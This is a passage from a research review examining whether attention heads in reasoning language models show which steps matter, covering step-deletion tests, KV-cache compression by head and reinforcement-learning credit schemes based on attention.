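Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tried to separate attention to content from attention to position. They measured how much the final-answer token attends to the trace, first with the sentences in their original order and then with them shuffled. They treated a gap of at least 7 percentage points between the two as a sign that the model responds to content. The table gives the range over five sets of questions, with 50 examples from each.

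| Model | Gap between original and shuffled traces |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0 to 6 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 to 15 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3 to 19 points |

On school mathematics, the smallest model had no gap, yet deleting a single step changed its answer 55 percent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that its attention is purely positional even though its answers depend on the steps. If so, attention can fail to reveal that a model uses its reasoning.

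However, shuffling changes the order of the sentences but not their content. A head that attends to a useful sentence because of its content would still attend to it in the shuffled trace, and the total attention to the trace could stay the same. A gap of zero therefore doesn't rule out attention to content. For receiver heads, a more informative test would be to move one heavily attended sentence and see whether the stripe moves with it. If the stripe stays where it was, position is the cause, and if it follows the sentence, something in the sentence attracts the attention. This could still be the sentence's punctuation or length.

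The same paper also reports a test of whether single steps matter to the answer. The researchers gave 16 models their own traces with one step missing and asked for the answer again. On school mathematics, deleting a step changed the answer 91 percent of the time in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 88 percent in OpenAI's o4-mini, but only 9 percent in GPT-5.4 and 1 percent in Kimi-K2.5. Yet Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on these problems was only 2 percent when it answered directly, compared with 96 percent when it reasoned first.

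In a model like Kimi-K2.5, the trace as a whole is essential, but almost no single sentence is. A head could therefore fetch and use a sentence's content even if removing that sentence would not change the answer. In the distilled R1 models, nearly every step seems to matter, so attention would do little to distinguish important steps from the rest. The 91 percent would be easier to interpret alongside the share of answers that change when a model gets its complete trace back, since asking it to answer again may cause some of the changes.

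Low rates are compatible with a model that uses its steps and has a modest amount of redundancy, although Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy can't explain them. They reason that if a trace contained k separate routes to the answer, deleting a step would change the answer at most one time in k, so a rate of 0.1 percent would require 1,000 routes. But if each route is enough by itself, two are sufficient to bring the rate to zero, because deleting a step always leaves one intact.

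### Sentences that people consider decisive

The most favorable result for using attention to identify important sentences comes from a study of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to reason about short stories. In a typical story, one character moves an object after another has left the room, and the question is where the absent character thinks it is. Three doctoral students marked the sentences needed to answer the question in each of 100 stories. In 89 percent of cases, the three sentences that the model attended to most while reasoning and answering included all the marked ones.

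This is far better than picking sentences at random. In a story of ten sentences with two marked ones, three random sentences would include both only about 7 percent of the time. But a fairer comparison would use the model before training, or a simple rule such as picking the sentences that mention the object, because these stories follow a pattern and the decisive event may be easy to find without reasoning about beliefs.

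Zhong and colleagues also studied a different kind of attention, averaged over all heads in the last layer and directed at sentences in the story rather than in the model's trace. A story tends to state each decisive fact once, whereas a trace repeats intermediate results and includes some that the model later drops. Attention may be a better guide to importance when the information the model needs appears only once in the text.

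The students' marks show which sentences a person would use, but the model could have relied on others. A separate experiment provides some evidence that it used the decisive facts. The researchers changed a few words in each story to flip the correct answer, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On one set of stories, the trained model's accuracy fell only from 89 to 81 percent, so it must have given the new correct answer in at least 79 percent of the stories it had originally answered correctly. Its answers clearly depend on those words. But the researchers report the attention and rewriting results separately, so the results don't show whether the model's remaining errors occur when it gives the changed sentence little attention.

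## Using these heads to save memory and guide training

Researchers have begun to use attention heads to decide which parts of a reasoning trace a model should keep in memory and which tokens training should reinforce. These applications also test whether attention shows which parts of a trace matter. If it does, keeping or rewarding the tokens that certain heads attend to should work better than using random heads or tokens. The experiments used models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters.

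### Why long traces strain the cache

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the keys and values of one token take 128 kilobytes of the KV cache at the usual precision, so a trace of 16,000 tokens takes about 2 gigabytes. A server needs a separate cache for each user. Even small models write tens of thousands of tokens per answer on competition mathematics, according to *AbridgeKV* (2026). At that length, most of the cache holds the model's own reasoning instead of the prompt.

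Some methods save memory by dropping tokens from every head's cache, usually those that have received little attention. The survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) warns that these tokens may become critical later. Other methods let certain heads keep every token and limit the rest to the most recent tokens and the first few, which include the attention sink. *Not All Heads Matter* (Fu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced HeadKV, an early method that treated heads differently. It gave more memory to heads that attended to the right answer in a needle test that also required reasoning. With 1.5 percent of the cache, it kept 97 percent of a model's performance on questions about documents.

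### Heads that need the whole text

Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Heads Matter for Reasoning?*, used reinforcement learning to find the heads that a reasoning model can't afford to limit. They mixed two versions of each head's output:

$$o = \alpha\, o_{\mathrm{full}} + (1-\alpha)\, o_{\mathrm{local}}$$

The full version can attend to the entire text, while the local version can attend only to the first and most recent tokens. The team froze the model and trained only the values of α, on 3,000 mathematics problems the model could already solve. Correct answers earned a reward, and a penalty pushed every α toward zero. An α therefore stayed high only if the model gave fewer correct answers when that head couldn't attend to the middle of the text. The team calls the heads with the highest values reasoning-critical. These heads kept a full cache in the final tests, while the others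 kept only the first 16 tokens and the latest 64.

Compressing a head is a more specific intervention than the receiver-head ablations, because a compressed head can still use recent text. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which scored 83.0 percent with a full cache.

| Method | What it favors | 20% of cache removed | 40% removed | 60% removed | 80% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
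| Du and colleagues | Reasoning-critical heads | 84.4 | 84.6 | 78.0 | 49.6 |
| DuoAttention | Retrieval heads | 84.4 | 81.6 | 69.0 | 28.6 |
| R-KV | Attended tokens that aren't redundant | 79.8 | 77.8 | 56.8 | 18.8 |
| H2O | Tokens with the most attention so far | 60.6 | 27.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |

DuoAttention selects heads by how much their output matters for recalling passages from a long artificial text, so its retrieval heads may not have high retrieval scores.

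The team also compressed heads in the opposite order, starting with the highest-ranked. In the distilled Llama and Qwen-7B models, accuracy fell much faster when they compressed reasoning-critical heads than when they compressed retrieval heads or heads in random order. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accuracy fell about equally fast for reasoning-critical and retrieval heads, so the two groups are evidently less distinct in that model. Keeping its reasoning-critical heads still gave better results at high compression.

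The models also differed in how much compression they could tolerate, from 20 to 60 percent depending on the task. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was the hardest to compress. Du and colleagues attribute this to its design, in which seven heads share each set of keys and values, compared with four in the other two models. A whole group must keep a full cache if any of its heads needs one. If a random tenth of heads needed the whole text, 34 percent of groups of four would contain at least one such head, as would 52 percent of groups of seven.

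### How compressed models fail

Du and colleagues classified the failures on problems that each model could solve with a full cache. Compressing reasoning-critical heads mostly caused repetition and wrong answers, while compressing retrieval heads mostly caused overlong traces that stayed fluent but hit the length limit before reaching an answer. In one example of repetition, the model repeatedly wrote that 1111 is 7 × 11 × 13, although that product is 1,001.

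The team concludes that reasoning-critical heads keep the reasoning consistent. However, each failure counts as only one type, so a trace that has already looped or ended in a wrong answer can't also count as overlong. Overlong traces may be rare in this group only because the damage shows up sooner. The latest 64 tokens would also be enough for an induction head to keep a short loop going after the heads have lost all earlier tokens.

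Compressed heads lose the question, which may explain the drop in accuracy. Each keeps the first 16 tokens, but the prompt for mathematics problems opens with several lines of instructions, so those tokens end before the problem begins. A head may therefore be reasoning-critical because it rereads the question, even if it makes little use of earlier reasoning. During selection, however, heads kept the first 128 tokens, which probably included part of the question. Keeping the whole prompt in every head would help show whether these heads matter for rereading the question or for using earlier reasoning. Lost attention sinks probably don't explain the drop, because the first 16 tokens include the main sink and Wong and colleagues found no secondary sinks in the distilled Llama model.

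With 80 percent of the Llama model's heads compressed, lengthening the window to the first 64 and latest 256 tokens also raised accuracy from 40.6 to 64.6 percent. The first 64 tokens barely extend past the instructions, so most of the gain probably came from the recent text. This suggests that some of the information the heads had lost was only a few sentences back.

### Dropping tokens at random

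*Random Attention* (2026) provides a stricter control for methods that keep heavily attended tokens. The control keeps the prompt and drops other tokens at random in each head. Across four models and six reasoning tasks, it worked as well as the strongest method that scores tokens. Most of the difference between scoring methods came from whether they happened to keep the prompt.

The paper explains this by redundancy. Models restate the results they still need, and each head has its own copy of the trace. Suppose eight heads could each supply a number, and each keeps a random quarter of its cache. If the number appears once, the chance that all eight lose it is 0.75^8, or about 10 percent. If the trace states it three times, there are 24 copies, and the chance of losing them all is about 1 in 1,000. So a heavily attended sentence can contain useful information and still be no more worth keeping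 than any other, because the information is available elsewhere.

By contrast, *Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that H2O and a variant of SnapKV, another attention-based method, worked best for reasoning models. The paper takes this as a sign that tracking heavily attended tokens is useful. Early tokens have had more time to accumulate attention, so H2O may have done well partly because it kept the prompt. Yet H2O was by far the worst method in the table above, so these rankings evidently depend on the setup. The paper also found that small caches can make traces longer, which offsets some of the savings.

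Random eviction treats all heads alike, so its success doesn't contradict the finding that some heads need a full cache more than others.

### Pruning 97 to 99 percent of the attention

*Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) removed parts of the attention map to make long traces easier to study. Its algorithm divides the text into blocks of 32 tokens. For each block, it finds the earlier blocks whose keys best match its queries and removes attention to all others. It then looks for the smallest number of blocks it can keep without changing the model's next two tokens. On traces of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, this removed 97 to 99 percent of the links between tokens, but the peaks in the attention map remained visible.

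Two matching tokens are a weak criterion, because recent text is often enough to predict the next two words. In a 10,000-token trace, a token can attend to about 5,000 earlier ones on average, so even a fixed rule that keeps only the first 16 and latest 64 would remove more than 98 percent of the links. A natural control would keep the same number of blocks as Stream but choose only the first and most recent ones. If the model still wrote the same two tokens, the distant blocks that Stream selected were not necessary to produce them. However, Rosser and colleagues report that once two tokens match, the rest of the output usually does too, so the criterion is somewhat stronger than it looks.

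The needle test is more convincing because the model can't get the answer from recent text. In this test, the algorithm removed 90 to 96 percent of the links in Gemma 3 1B, and the model still retrieved the first two tokens of the needle.

The algorithm ranks blocks by queries and keys and ignores value vectors, so it can keep an attention sink as readily as a useful result. The paper makes no causal claims. It also reports different receiver heads at different text lengths, which suggests that the consistency Bogdan's team measured may not hold when length varies a lot.

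But the fixed blocks do remove the original receiver-head analysis's bias toward short sentences. In the longer traces, attention through receiver heads still peaked at planning, uncertainty and self-checking, so sentence length is probably not the only reason those types score high. In shorter traces, computation dominated instead.

### Rewarding preplan and anchor tokens

Reinforcement learning usually gives every token in an answer the same credit. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, Li and colleagues used attention to give some tokens more. They started from the local and global heads described earlier, the 30 percent with the shortest and longest average reach, and computed two scores:

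$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar{A}^{\,\mathrm{local}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,10) \qquad \mathrm{FAI}_s = \underset{s+10 \,\le\, t \,\le\, s+50}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \bar{A}^{\,\mathrm{global}}_{t,s}$$

WAAD measures how far back a token attends in local heads, with distances capped at 10 tokens. It rises when a new phrase begins and falls as the phrase continues. The tokens where WAAD changes most sharply are called preplan tokens, which the team believes set up the next step. FAI measures how much attention a token receives in global heads from tokens 10 to 50 places later. Tokens with high FAI are called anchors, such as definitions and intermediate results. An anchor follows or coincides with a preplan token 53 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent by chance.

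During training, the team multiplied the credit of the top 40 percent of tokens by 1.5. The combined version also moves part of the bonus from an anchor that mainly continues a phrase to the preplan token that introduced the phrase. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems. The lengths are maximum token counts.

| Tokens that receive extra credit | Qwen3-4B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 1,000 tokens | Qwen3-4B, 8,000 tokens |
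|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1 | 39.4 | 44.8 |
| Random | 37.1 | 39.6 | 44.7 |
| Those the model was least certain about | 37.2 | 40.1 | 44.5 |
| Anchors | 38.2 | 42.1 | 47.1 |
| Preplan tokens | 38.6 | 41.3 | 47.2 |
| Combined | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

Attention picks out tokens that are useful to reinforce. The combined version beat extra credit for random tokens on all five problem sets in all three settings. In the 8-billion-parameter model, extra credit for all tokens gave 39.8 percent accuracy, so the gain doesn't come from stronger training overall. Extra credit for the 40 percent of tokens with the lowest FAI reduced accuracy to 33.1 percent.

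It is less clear that the reasoning depends on a few anchors. If it did, rewarding the top 20 percent of tokens should capture most of the benefit, but that version scored only 40.6 percent. The team also compared different shares of tokens on the same tests they used to report the gain, which favors the 40 percent share they chose. A different control would reward content words or the first words of sentences. If that worked as well, attention would be useful mainly because it separates such words from punctuation and filler.

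Li and colleagues also replaced single tokens in 70 problems and let the model continue. Replacing an anchor left less content-word overlap with the original text (0.53) than replacing a token with low FAI (0.63). This supports the idea that anchors influence what follows. But replacing a number or a noun changes the later text whether or not global heads carry its influence, so the comparison should match tokens by word type and by how certain the model was.

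The team reports that receiver heads identify many of the same anchors. Peaks from receiver heads and global heads coincided 61 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent by chance. But FAI covers a much shorter range than the original receiver-head score. Four average sentences in the traces from Bogdan's team span nearly 120 tokens, so FAI's 10-to-50-token window falls mostly within the range that the receiver-head score excludes. A token can be an anchor for the next sentence or two without belonging to a broadcasting sentence. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) develops a related method that traces how attention connects tokens to the final answer and gives more credit to tokens with high flow.

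### Key-Focus Heads and shorter traces

In *ATTNPO*, Nie, Ding and colleagues (2026) used attention to shorten traces. They looked for heads that attend more to essential steps than to redundant ones while the model writes its final answer. To find these heads, they took 300 problems that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B usually solved and chose a correct trace of median length for each. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled every step as essential or redundant, and the team kept only the steps that all three labeled the same way. Agreement before this filter was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

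For each head, the team compared every essential step with every redundant step in the same trace and counted how often the essential step received more attention per token. For the best head, this happened in 95 percent of pairs in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 96 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Most heads did no better than chance. The team calls the best heads Key-Focus Heads and used three in each model. They are in layers 16 to 23, close to the Reasoning-Focus Heads that Zhang and colleagues found in the same models.

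As with the Reasoning-Focus Heads, copying from the trace could explain much of the 95 percent accuracy. On easy problems, models tend to find the solution before checking it, so a rule that prefers earlier steps could also score well. The team also deleted 30 percent of the steps from traces on harder problems and had the model write its answer from what remained. Deleting the steps that received the most attention reduced accuracy, while deleting those that received the least made little difference. The heads therefore attend to text that the model needs for its answer, though that text could be mostly the conclusion.

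Training rewarded correct answers, with larger rewards for shorter ones. When training made a correct answer more likely, the method gave less credit to its redundant steps. When training made a correct answer less likely because it was too long, the method removed the penalty from its essential steps. The main control used the same reward but gave every step equal credit. Results are averages over six sets of math problems.

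| Model | Training | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | None | 54.5% | 8,005 |
| | Uniform credit | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| | Credit based on attention | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 70.2% | 6,561 |
| | Uniform credit | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| | Credit based on attention | 73.1% | 2,922 |

Nie and colleagues emphasize that the smaller model gained 7.3 points in accuracy, but it gained 7.7 with uniform credit. Attention-based credit instead helped by shortening traces a further 23 and 31 percent, while lowering accuracy by about half a point. The team reports that doubling the length penalty, which might be a simpler way to shorten traces, severely damaged the 7-billion-parameter model even with uniform credit.

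This comparison shows that treating steps differently helps, but not that Key-Focus Heads are needed. The team split traces at phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check", and these phrases became much rarer during training. A method that gave less credit to every step beginning with one of them might achieve much of the same saving. Using random heads as another control would show how much of the benefit depends on choosing the right ones.

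### Training on retrieval heads

In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki directly compared different sets of heads. They had a model answer ordinary chat requests twice, once intact and once with its retrieval heads masked, and trained it to prefer the answers it gave when intact. For comparison, they repeated the training with the worse answers taken from other sources. The table shows scores on HELMET, a set of tests on long documents.

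| Source of the worse answers | Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 tokens | Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 8,000 tokens | Qwen3-8B, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 56.0 | 46.4 | 53.2 | 44.7 |
| Retrieval heads masked | 58.1 | 48.7 | 53.8 | 45.6 |
| Other heads masked | 56.5 | 47.2 | 53.0 | 45.5 |
| Random heads masked | 56.7 | 47.0 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| A smaller model | 56.8 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 45.5 |

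At 128,000 tokens, Llama gained 2.3 points with retrieval heads masked and 0.8 with the same number of other heads masked, so about two thirds of the gain seems specific to retrieval heads. The gain was largest where the model has to refer back to particular passages. The score for citing sources rose from 3.1 to 5.3 with retrieval heads masked, but only to 3.5 with other heads masked. Training also raised the retrieval scores of the masked heads by an average of 0.051 and those of the remaining heads by 0.001, even though the training requests averaged 64 tokens and the answers about 500.

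In Qwen3-8B, the differences at 128,000 tokens are too small to show an advantage for masking retrieval heads, and masking random heads did slightly better. Ma and Okazaki suggest that masking works best when retrieval depends on a few heads, because otherwise the remaining heads compensate and the answers with and without masking are too similar to learn from. Their results fit this explanation, but they tested only four models.

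The other two models are versions of Olmo-3-7B. At 8,000 tokens, the ordinary chat version gained 1.8 points and the reasoning version only 0.2. The paper suggests that the needle test may identify retrieval heads less accurately in the reasoning version because it writes a trace before copying the answer.
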